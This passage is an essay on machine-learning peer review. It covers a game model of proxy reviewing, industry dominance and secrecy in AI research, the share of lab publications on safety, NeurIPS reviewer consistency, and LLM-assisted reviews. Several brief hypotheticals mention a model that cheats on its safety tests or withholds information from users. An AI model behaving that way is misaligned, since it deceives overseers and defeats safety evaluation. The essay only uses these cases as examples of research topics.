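Authors in the game choose between acceptance-oriented work, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory work, whose recognition is less certain. Reviewers choose between proxy assessment and careful assessment. Proxy assessment relies on signs of merit that are quick to check, such as polished presentation, a standard set of experiments or an automated verdict. Careful assessment means taking the time to understand the argument and check the claims that matter. None of these choices depends on topic, so a safety researcher can do acceptance-oriented work, such as another benchmark, and a capability researcher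 can do exploratory work.

Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of assessments made by proxy. An author who picks acceptance-oriented over exploratory work gains

α + β × y,

and a reviewer who picks proxy over careful assessment gains

γ + κ × x.

A negative gain is a loss. Here α is the author's gain when every reviewer is careful, and β is how much that gain rises if all reviewers rely on proxies. Similarly, γ is the reviewer's gain when every author explores, and κ is how much that gain rises if all authors chase acceptance. κ might be positive because papers aimed at acceptance take fewer resources to produce, so there may be more of them to review, and a shortcut that saves time on each paper becomes more tempting.

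As an invented example, suppose an acceptance is worth 1 to an author and exploratory work takes extra effort worth 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 60% of exploratory papers and 30% of acceptance-oriented ones, while reviewers using proxies accept 30% and 50%. With careful reviewers, chasing acceptance saves effort worth 0.1 but lowers expected acceptances by 0.3, so α = −0.2. With proxy reviewers, it saves the same effort and raises expected acceptances by 0.2. The total gain is 0.3, which is 0.5 more than with careful reviewers, so β = 0.5. Suppose also that shortcuts save reviewers effort worth 0.4 at the normal workload, and that doing the job properly is worth 0.5 to them. Then γ = −0.1. If the workload doubles when every author chases acceptance, shortcuts save another 0.4, so κ = 0.4.

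Each side is indifferent when its gain is zero. This gives two thresholds:

y* = −α/β = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4

x* = −γ/κ = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25

Authors do better by chasing acceptance once more than 40% of assessments rely on proxies. Reviewers do better by relying on proxies once more than 25% of authors chase acceptance. The table shows what happens from three starting points.

| Authors chasing acceptance (x) | Proxy assessments (y) | Author's gain from chasing acceptance | Reviewer's gain from using proxies | First movement |
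|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.06 | Both practices decline |
| 90% | 90% | +0.25 | +0.26 | Both practices spread |
| 20% | 60% | +0.10 | −0.02 | More authors chase acceptance; reviewers slowly become more careful |

From the last starting point, authors have much more reason to change their behavior than reviewers do. If both adjust at the same speed, the share of authors chasing acceptance passes 25% while well over 40% of assessments still rely on proxies. Reviewers then turn back to proxies, and the community ends up driven by proxies.

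A community of careful reviewers and exploring authors is stable because anyone who deviates alone is worse off. An author who starts chasing acceptance loses 0.2, and a reviewer who starts cutting corners loses 0.1. A community where everyone relies on proxies is also stable, because an author who explores alone loses 0.3, as does a reviewer who is careful alone. Even if they would all prefer the careful community, no one gains by switching first.

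This is also why a small reform can fail. Suppose a conference dominated by proxies offers careful reviewers a reward worth 0.2. Using proxies still yields 0.1 more, so neither reviewers nor authors have reason to change. The reward would have to exceed γ + κ, which is 0.3 here. The conference could instead hire outside experts to assess a share of the papers carefully and decide which of those to accept. If they handled half of all papers, chasing acceptance would still yield an author 0.05 more than exploring. The share has to exceed 1 + α/β, or 60%, before authors switch.

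A reform that is too small in one community might be enough in another that is already close to tipping, and a large reform need not last forever. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues started with 80% of authors chasing acceptance and 80% of assessments by proxy, then paid reviewers for careful work. When the payments lasted 43 units of time, the community went on improving without them. When they stopped earlier, it slid back. (The units don't correspond to months or conference rounds.)

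Making papers easier to produce can also ruin a careful community before any reviewer becomes lazier. In another simulation, letting authors who chased acceptance submit two papers for every exploratory one was enough to make their strategy more rewarding, even when every reviewer was careful. This may be the most worrying result in the paper, given how fast submissions are growing at ICLR and ICML.

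The game doesn't show whether a proxy-driven community is worse for science. In the main example, the two stable communities accept the same share of submissions, so if an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one, the proxy-driven community produces 40% less value. That community produces more value if an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 20% more than an exploratory one. Someone who credits steady benchmark gains for most of AI's progress could therefore accept the game's results without being alarmed by them.

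### Whether real conferences fit the game

Liu and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration and did not fit the model to data, so the game shows that such a trap is possible, not that NeurIPS or any other conference is in one. The trap requires both β and κ to be positive, and the evidence for each is indirect.

On κ, *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that more submissions lead to less attention for each paper and more rushed decisions. This is plausible, but conferences also recruit more reviewers as they grow. At ICLR 2026, the average active reviewer wrote about four reviews. If reviewer numbers keep pace with submissions, acceptance-oriented work adds little to each reviewer's load, and κ could be close to zero.

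The best hints about β come from automated reviewing, which takes little effort if nobody checks it. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) compared the top papers picked by a GPT-based ranking system with those picked by human reviewers. At every conference compared, the system's picks were closer in subject to other papers at the same conference than the human reviewers' picks were. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result for 139 Austrian grant proposals, where human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. Both results suggest that unusual work would be selected less often if reviewers let such systems decide for them.

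Human reviewers don't seem to accept familiar work readily. ICLR asked its reviewers to rate novelty in 2022 and 2023, and *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) examined the papers that reviewers agreed were at either extreme. ICLR essentially always rejected a paper when all its reviewers rated its novelty low. This counts against a crude version of the view, in which only the benchmark score matters. The evidence is weakened, though, by the possibility that reviewers who dislike a paper for other reasons mark down its novelty too. Novel work can also be easy to measure, as when a new method sets a record.

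### Telling the two diagnoses apart

On both diagnoses, a lack of clear scores slows safety research, so we should expect safety topics with clear scores to grow faster than conceptual ones either way. Comparing safety and capability papers that are equally easy to measure would help tell the two diagnoses apart.

| Kind of work | If only measurability matters | If there is also a preference for capabilities |
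|---|---|---|
| Capability work with a clear score | Does well | Does well |
| Safety work with a clear score | Does equally well | Does less well |
| Exploratory capability work | Does badly | Does somewhat better than conceptual safety work |
| Conceptual safety work | Does equally badly | Does worst |

A conference could test reviewers' role in this by sending them papers of similar quality from all four groups. If a clear score raised a paper's marks and topic made no difference among papers with similar evidence, measurability would be the better explanation. If capability papers still got higher marks, reviewers would have to be responding to the topic or to something associated with it, such as commercial promise.

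If the system rewards whatever is easy to measure, that should also show in which topics researchers choose. After somebody publishes the first good benchmark for a neglected safety problem, papers on that problem should multiply about as fast as papers on a capability do after a comparable benchmark. People tend to build benchmarks for subjects that are already becoming popular, so the test would also need to include similar topics that didn't get one. Conceptual safety work should stay rare at conferences even if interest in safety grows, unless someone finds a way to score it.

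Even if conceptual papers are rare at conferences, the reason would still need checking, because researchers can publish conceptual work as online essays and never submit it to a conference. If they don't submit because they expect a rejection, that supports the measurability view. But if they prefer a different audience, changing how reviewers judge papers would not lead them to submit.

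## The view that companies, not conferences, decide which capabilities are pursued

Reviewers who favor capability results, or whatever is easy to measure, can influence only people who want a paper accepted. Most people who build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, now work for companies that pay them to improve products. If those companies would fund the same work without conferences, reforming peer review would do little to slow capability research or make the leading systems safer.

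### Who builds the leading models

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five more with companies. Stanford HAI takes its list from the research organisation Epoch AI, which selects models for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. The list covers finished models, so it doesn't credit a university when a company builds a model on the university's ideas.

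Eastwood, summarising a *Science* paper by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson for the MIT Sloan School of Management, writes that universities and companies split AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s. Companies then gained an advantage in computing power and data, which also made it easier for them to hire talent and develop leading benchmarks. If companies develop the leading benchmarks, they partly decide what the scores in conference papers measure.

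The best evidence for this view is probably how much computing power companies have. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In a separate count, it found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. In *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*, Epoch AI uses the electric power of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that their computing power equals that of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips.

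University researchers have far less computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Comparing one person with a company that also has to serve its customers exaggerates the gap. But if 100 such researchers pooled their chips, and all were H100s, OpenAI would still have over 4,000 times as many.

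A university team can publish a promising training method, but usually only a company can test whether it still works in a very large model. The company chooses which methods to try and which abilities to train for, and it can base those choices on what customers will pay for rather than on what NeurIPS reviewers would think.

### What companies keep to themselves

Conferences used to have more influence inside companies. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes how big technology firms lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Those who accepted had much the same reasons as professors to please reviewers. After ChatGPT set off a commercial race, top AI firms began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

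The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the work behind the transformer. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the new rules made it particularly hard to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field.

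ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that teams working on Gemini, Google's commercial model, had more access to resources than research teams did. It also found no sign that the tensions had slowed product development. This fits the view that capability work doesn't depend on academic credit, but the article appeared too soon after the embargo became public to show any long-term effect.

Meta seems to have moved in the same direction. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that FAIR, the company's fundamental research laboratory, would have to submit its work for additional review before publication. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing.

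The wider figures mostly fit these reports. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for 4. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. This fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six evidently leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Part of the fall may reflect more collaboration, and the most-cited list for a recent year can still change as citations accumulate.

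Secrecy can also affect findings about safety. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly support letting outside evaluators publish their conclusions independently, but have privately sought significant control over what evaluators can publish. The companies worry about trade secrets, and one of Reuters' sources said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

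Some people who worry about AI risk are glad when companies publish less. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* applauds DeepMind for apparently avoiding hype and holding back some of its research, because published capability results help rivals and speed up the race. If this is right, conferences that reward companies for publishing capability results are more worrying than companies that ignore conferences. But secrecy slows rivals only if they can't make the same discovery, and well-funded competitors often can.

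### The safety share of company publications

Companies still publish enough to estimate how much of their research concerns safety. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, used each title to estimate the probabilities that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. A piece counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one.

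For each company, the author used a binomial regression with a piecewise-linear spline (joined straight segments) to estimate the chance that a piece published at a given time was about safety, with 90% confidence intervals. Anthropic's share of safety pieces clearly fell, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, but also raises the possibility that Anthropic does as much safety research as before and its product teams have become more vocal.

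A title is weak evidence of what a paper is about, and some papers are hard to classify even after reading them. OpenAI's posts average about six a year, so a few of them can noticeably change its curve. The method also gives equal weight to a short note and a year-long project. Levels aren't comparable between companies either, because a post on a company's front page has to meet a different standard from an entry in a list of papers. The author acknowledges this and calls the equal weighting the analysis's biggest fault.

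Publication restrictions make the shares even harder to interpret. Suppose a company completes 20 safety papers and 80 others in a year. If it publishes everything, its safety share is 20%. If it holds back half of the others for competitive reasons, the share rises to 33%, even though the company has done no more safety research. If it also holds back half of the safety papers because they expose faults in its products, the share returns to 20%. DeepMind's reported rules could raise or lower its share. Some safety researchers there have told the analyst that they find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, but this is hearsay from a few acquaintances.

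In a broader comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%. Including reliability makes this a fairly generous definition of safety research, since companies have commercial reasons to want reliable products. Neither analysis measures the staff time or computing power that companies devote to safety, which would be much better evidence of their priorities.

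### How open research reaches companies

The main reply is that companies depend on a research community they don't run. Universities train many of the people they hire, and conference papers help companies decide whom to recruit. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a finding that 25% of AI researchers at the top five institutions in the Nature Index, a ranking by research output, move to industry. A student who spent their doctorate learning to improve benchmark scores will bring those skills and interests to a company, even if the company doesn't ask them to keep publishing.

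*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined the affiliations on all accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 and reports that many leading authors combine university posts with research positions at major AI companies. These researchers could bring academic priorities into companies or, just as easily, company priorities into universities.

A company that restricts publication should find it harder to recruit and keep researchers who value it. According to figures from the data company Zeki, reported by Nolan, DeepMind's hires per departure among researchers and advanced engineers fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but publication was probably one consideration among several. Of those who left in the past year, 21% went to Meta,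 which had reportedly tightened its own rules, and current and former staff also mentioned pay, shares in rival companies and low morale.

Universities also produce most of the open research that companies can draw on. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. Academic institutions produced 4,851 and companies 1,425, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any university. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues from papers at leading language-processing conferences that researchers with few chips can still do influential work, though it notes earlier evidence that GPU resources are associated with more citations.

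The transformer shows how a method can pass from a conference to a frontier system. In September 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who worked at universities, posted a paper on attention, which lets a translation network focus on the most relevant words of the original sentence. They presented it at ICLR 2015. In June 2017 a Google team posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout, and presented it at NeurIPS that December. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in June 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and the model behind ChatGPT in November 2022. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, calls the transformer a fundamental component of OpenAI's models.

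This history only partly supports the reply. Academics supplied an essential idea, and open publication let a rival use Google's version of it. But Google had the chips to develop the transformer, and OpenAI decided to keep making it bigger. If Google kept a comparable invention secret today, a rival would build on it later or not at all.

Open research can also reach companies without a conference. Keller Jordan and collaborators described Muon, the training algorithm that *The Polar Express* speeds up, in an online post in December 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it released in July 2025. Muon had therefore already worked well in a leading model by the time ICLR honoured *The Polar Express*. Reviewers played no part in Muon's adoption, so examples of companies using open research don't by themselves show that conference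 incentives matter.

Other methods begin inside a company and reach academics later. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI published benchmark results and a general description but not the full training method. In January 2025 another company, DeepSeek, published a detailed account of how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1, which researchers elsewhere could build on. According to *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning and robotics formed the largest and fastest-growing field at the conference. Some of that growth could come from academics following companies, though Praas and colleagues also link it to robots and autonomous agents.

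The reply is therefore more convincing about people than about methods. Conferences probably influence what future company researchers learn to do, but that influence takes years to reach a product, and an employer can redirect a new recruit in weeks. One could measure this influence by comparing researchers of similar ability who joined the same company with different publication records, and checking whether those who had published on safety kept working on it.

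### Whether the field corrects itself

A related view is that conferences matter but don't need reform. On this account, researchers neglected safety while its dangers were hypothetical, then turned to it once language models began to misbehave in front of millions of users. Conferences do now accept many more safety papers. But visible failures also give researchers something to measure, so one would expect the same growth if reviewers reward measurable results.

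Company publications only partly fit the argument. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* treats the rising share of OpenAI's research devoted to safety as rational behaviour for a company whose models are becoming more powerful. Anthropic's models also became more powerful over those years, but its share fell. Either the two companies responded differently to similar dangers, or the shares mostly reflect what each chose to publish.

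Money could also draw researchers to safety. Allen and Taufer point out that when promotion depends on grants, academics may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they consider most important. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%, which presumably makes it harder to ignore what funders want. If money explains the growth, researchers without safety grants should have been much less likely to take up safety work, and many of those with grants should leave when their funding ends.

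It is harder to rule out that researchers are following fashion. Praas and colleagues report that research on AI for science also boomed at NeurIPS 2025, and they credit technical breakthroughs rather than a newly visible danger. Researchers could likewise be moving to safety because it has become a lively subject with plenty of new results.

Studying what happens after a specific discovery would help separate these explanations. Suppose someone shows that a widely used model cheats on its safety tests, and papers on such cheating rise from 20 a year to 60. Meanwhile, papers on a similar safety problem, with the same funders but no comparable discovery, rise from 20 to 35. Funding and general enthusiasm for safety would then account for roughly 15 of the 40 extra papers, and the discovery for the other 25. Researchers might have written some of those 25 papers just because the discovery made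 the topic popular. If they are responding to the danger itself, they would probably keep working on it after the excitement fades and move on once they have good evidence that someone has fixed it.

The growth also probably didn't happen "without any reform". NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements in 2020 and a position paper track in 2025, so some safety research may have been accepted because the rules changed. Comparing conferences that made such changes with similar ones that didn't would give a rough estimate of how much.

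Even genuine self-correction might be too slow. If Hendrycks and Mazeika are right that early design decisions largely determine a system's safety, researchers who wait for visible failures will start work after many of those decisions have been made. They would also get no warning of a danger whose first clear sign is a catastrophe. And the number of safety papers can rise while their share of the field falls. ICLR submissions have grown fortyfold since 2017, so a safety topic whose submissions grew thirtyfold would now make up a smaller share of the total.

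## What reviewers are told to reward, and what they reward in practice

Unlike companies, authors who want a paper accepted cannot ignore what reviewers think of a result. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish instructions on what reviewers should value. If conferences favour capability work, the preference could come from those instructions or from how reviewers apply them.

### The written criteria

For 2026, NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, with some adjustments for certain types of contribution, such as theory. Quality means the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims. Clarity means an informed reader can follow the paper. To judge significance, reviewers consider whether other people are likely to use the ideas, whether the paper advances understanding, and whether it addresses "a difficult task in a better way than previous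 work".

A capability paper can show in one row of a results table that its method performs a task better than earlier methods. A paper that reveals a new way for models to mislead their users has no such improvement to report, so it has to qualify on other grounds, such as advancing understanding. NeurIPS allows this, but the reviewer has to be persuaded that the new understanding matters.

Safety work fits the originality criterion more easily. NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality doesn't require an entirely new method, and that new insight into existing methods, or an improvement in efficiency or fairness, is "equally valuable". Fairness is the closest thing to a safety goal in the general criteria. A reviewer could reasonably give the same credit for improvements in honesty or resistance to misuse.

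NeurIPS's reviewer instructions used to favour record scores more openly. Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 program chairs, reproduce that year's instructions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers had to consider whether a paper advanced "the state of the art in a demonstrable way". The 2026 version replaces "the state of the art" with "understanding/knowledge on the topic".

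ICML uses much the same four criteria in 2026, though it calls the first two soundness and presentation. Under significance, it asks whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". This wording mentions capabilities and not safety, but the difference means little because most safety research advances understanding or practice.

ICLR is the most explicit about state-of-the-art results. Its 2026 guide tells reviewers that a lack of them is not by itself grounds for rejection. The guide also reprints, as good examples, two reviews of papers on reinforcement learning algorithms from earlier conferences. The reviewer who leans toward rejection objects that the paper never shows that the problem it addresses exists, that most of its results aren't statistically significant, and that an older method does better at the video game Pong. The reviewer who leans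 toward acceptance still wants tests in more domains and a comparison of running times with rival algorithms. Someone who learned to review from these examples would demand good evidence, but would think of it mainly as performance comparisons.

The organisers of ICLR 2027 doubt that written criteria can settle what counts as important. In a post on submission policies, they divide the reviewer's job into judging correctness, which they say is mostly objective, and judging significance, which they say is "entirely subjective" and depends on the community's collective taste. On this account, a reviewer who thinks deceptive AI is a remote worry can follow every instruction and still give a good paper on deception a low score, even though the organisers list safety among the subjects they invite.

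### Social effects in the score

None of the three conferences has a separate score for making AI safer. Their instructions on social effects concern harm that a paper might cause. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* include potential negative societal impact in a question on limitations. Reviewers answer "yes" if the authors have addressed it adequately and offer suggestions if they haven't. The guidelines also tell reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for being frank about possible harms.

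Ethics does affect the overall score. At NeurIPS 2025, a paper with unaddressed ethical considerations could not earn a 5 or a 6, the two highest scores, and those considerations could justify a 1. ICML's 2026 scale has nearly the same wording. ICLR reviewers note any potential violation of the conference's code of ethics in a short, separate report. The questions they answer before recommending acceptance or rejection don't mention social harm.

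Suppose one paper makes training language models 20% cheaper and includes a candid paragraph on misuse, while another shows how to detect when a model is withholding information. Neither has an ethical problem, so neither loses marks. The second paper earns credit for its safety benefit only if reviewers consider that benefit significant. The rules therefore don't penalise safety work, but they do nothing to offset a preference for capabilities among reviewers.

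### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers to test how consistently reviewers apply the criteria. For the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence duplicated about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. They divided the reviewers at random but the area chairs by hand, so that both sides would have enough expertise. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports how the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They gave each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, split these at random into two committees, and didn't tell the committees about the second copy. The papers' authors knew about the duplication and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

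| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows what would happen if each committee accepted papers by lottery. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so two lotteries would produce different decisions on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees' disagreement rate was about a third lower. Annual submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier.

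Some of the disagreement was harmless. The chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs to look back at papers on which the committees had split, and 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and only 7% preferred the other committee's. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers were even less consistent about ethics. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common.

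Accepting fewer papers would have made the results more arbitrary. The two committees' choices of orals and spotlights barely overlapped, and if NeurIPS had accepted only those papers, the committees' decisions would have been just 8% more consistent than a lottery.

The experiment may slightly overestimate the noise, because some authors put more work into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee that gave the higher average score. The duplicated papers also had a lower acceptance rate per committee than the rest of the conference (22.7% versus 25.8%), perhaps for the same reason.

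Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 scores to find out where the inconsistency came from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave paper i, on a ten-point scale, as

score = f_i + b_j + e_ij.

Here f_i is the judgment that all of paper i's reviewers share, b_j is how generous reviewer j generally is, and e_ij is reviewer j's individual opinion of paper i. The variances were 1.28 for the shared judgment, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for individual opinion. So after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

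The true share due to individual opinion may be higher. If reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging three of them would cancel much of the noise, and the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and can move toward one another's views, in which case the model's estimate of shared judgment would include some of the committee's own opinion.

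Cortes and Lawrence call f_i the objective quality of a paper, but in their model it would also include any prejudice that all reviewers share. Suppose every reviewer took a point off any paper about AI safety. The two committees would agree about those papers as much as before, and the lost point would look like lower quality. The consistency experiments are therefore good evidence of noise, but they can't show whether reviewers share a bias. Removing the noise could even make a bias worse because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, inconsistent errors at least keep a conference from rejecting the same type of paper every time.

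### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22, which is weak but distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones.

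That is probably a bit too harsh. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and correlations tend to shrink over a narrow range. But the rejected papers cover a limited range too, and their scores still had some predictive value. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Other marks on the same form predicted citations better. Reviewers in 2014 also said whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident when a paper is clear, and that clear papers are easier to cite. Authors may know more about a paper's prospects than reviewers do. *Rejoinder* reports that researchers'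 rankings of their own ICML 2023 submissions strongly predicted citations.

Citations are a poor measure of what a safety paper contributes, because a warning can matter a great deal to a few developers and interest hardly anyone else. The result still matters for careers, because a university that hires someone for having two NeurIPS papers instead of one is partly rewarding luck, and the review scores behind those acceptances would have been little help in predicting which papers would become influential.

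### What reviewers object to

Review texts can show what reviewers want when they reject a paper. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) sorts the weaknesses that ICLR reviewers raised in 2024 and 2025 into categories that closely match authors' usual complaints. The categories include incremental improvement, insufficient baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), too few datasets, small-scale experiments and marginal gains. Another category covers problems whose importance the authors haven't justified. A reviewer sceptical of AI risk could raise that objection to a safety paper without finding anything wrong with its experiments.

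*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with reviews by three language models. The human reviewers often criticised the experiments, theory, generality, clarity and novelty of the methods. They also mentioned computing costs more often than the models did. That could count against safety methods that slow a system down, such as running a second model to monitor the first, although the study didn't compare safety papers with others.

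Requests for more experiments are hard to interpret. A reviewer who asks for another baseline may care only about record results, may suspect that the authors chose a weak baseline, or may simply find the request easy to write. *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020), a paper about natural language processing, argues that reviewers who are unsure how to judge a paper answer an easier question instead. For instance, they might ask whether they would have made the same choices, and mark the paper down if they wouldn't have.

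These shortcuts hurt short papers, which contain fewer experiments and are easier to fault. EMNLP 2020, a language-processing conference, accepted 16.7% of short papers and 24.6% of long ones. The organisers had warned reviewers against most of these shortcuts. Short papers may have been weaker, so the gap doesn't prove that reviewers ignored the warning, but it gives some reason to doubt that ICLR's advice about state-of-the-art results changes much by itself.

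Reviewers can also reward the wrong kind of effort. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) compares two papers with the same gain in performance. One gets it from a simple idea and reports two others that failed. The other combines three ideas without testing which of them helped. The first teaches readers more, but the second can look like the bigger contribution. *Troubling Trends* suggests that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job.

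*A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012) summarises a 2010 complaint by Yann LeCun, a former NeurIPS program chair, that conference reviewers favour small improvements to established methods and tend to reject innovative work. The complaint was an opinion, not a test result. The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues is better evidence that reviewers penalise novelty, but it studied research proposals outside machine learning rather than finished papers. ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings suggest that papers do badly when all their reviewers find them unoriginal.

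Reviewers may value novelty but disagree about which papers have it, which would reconcile these findings. In the 2014 data, the two committees' answers about whether a paper was different and potentially important had a correlation of only 0.27, about half that for overall quality. Such disagreement would mean that an author with an unusual idea faces more uncertainty than an author with a familiar one, even if no reviewer is against unusual ideas in principle.

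### Reviews written with language models

Reviewers increasingly use language models, which could make their objections more uniform. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites estimates that models substantially modified many reviews at ICLR 2024 and related conferences. Estimated use was higher close to the deadline, among reviewers who discussed papers less with authors, and among those who reported low confidence. If that pattern still holds, models have the most influence where reviewers have the least expertise, which may well include newer areas of safety.

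ICLR ran two detectors on every review for its 2026 conference and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. ICML assigned its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies, according to its *LLM Policy*. One bans language models. The other lets reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper's significance or list its strengths and weaknesses. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, for the 2027 conference, permits limited assistance, but reviewers who use it must also submit their own initial assessment and their exchanges with the model.

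The evidence on novelty is mixed. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that every model it tested significantly overlooked novelty when discussing a paper's weaknesses and focused on technical validity. The more recent comparison on ICLR 2026 papers found that both model and human reviews often raised concerns about the novelty of methods. Newer models may have improved, or the two studies may have counted different things.

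Language models that review papers can comment on novelty without judging it well. In *NovBench* (2026), GPT-4o and a model trained on peer reviews both recognised a paper's main claim to novelty but often missed some of the others. Their praise relied almost entirely on the authors' own descriptions of their contributions. General-purpose models also tended to be too favourable, while models trained on reviews were sometimes so critical that they may have invented faults. An author facing such a reviewer would benefit from claiming one big new idea in the introduction, even if the idea isn't new.

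The ICLR 2026 comparison found two other differences that could matter for safety work. The models' reviews cited insufficient comparisons with baselines more often than human reviews did. A paper that documents a previously unknown danger may have no baseline to compare with. The models also used a narrower range of scores, and none reproduced the gap in human ratings between papers chosen for posters and those chosen for orals. Two of the three models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the oral papers comparatively low ratings. A conference that relied on these models might therefore screen out weak papers reasonably well but do a poor job of finding exceptional ones.

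Automated checks can influence authors even if humans make the final decision. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, distinguishes checks for basic integrity problems, such as invented references, from checks that treat features such as robustness tests as signs of good science. Authors respond to the second kind by supplying whatever the software checks for and spending less time on theory or exploratory work. In Liu and colleagues' terms, such software makes proxy assessment easier and so increases the rewards for acceptance-oriented work.

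### How noise affects what authors do

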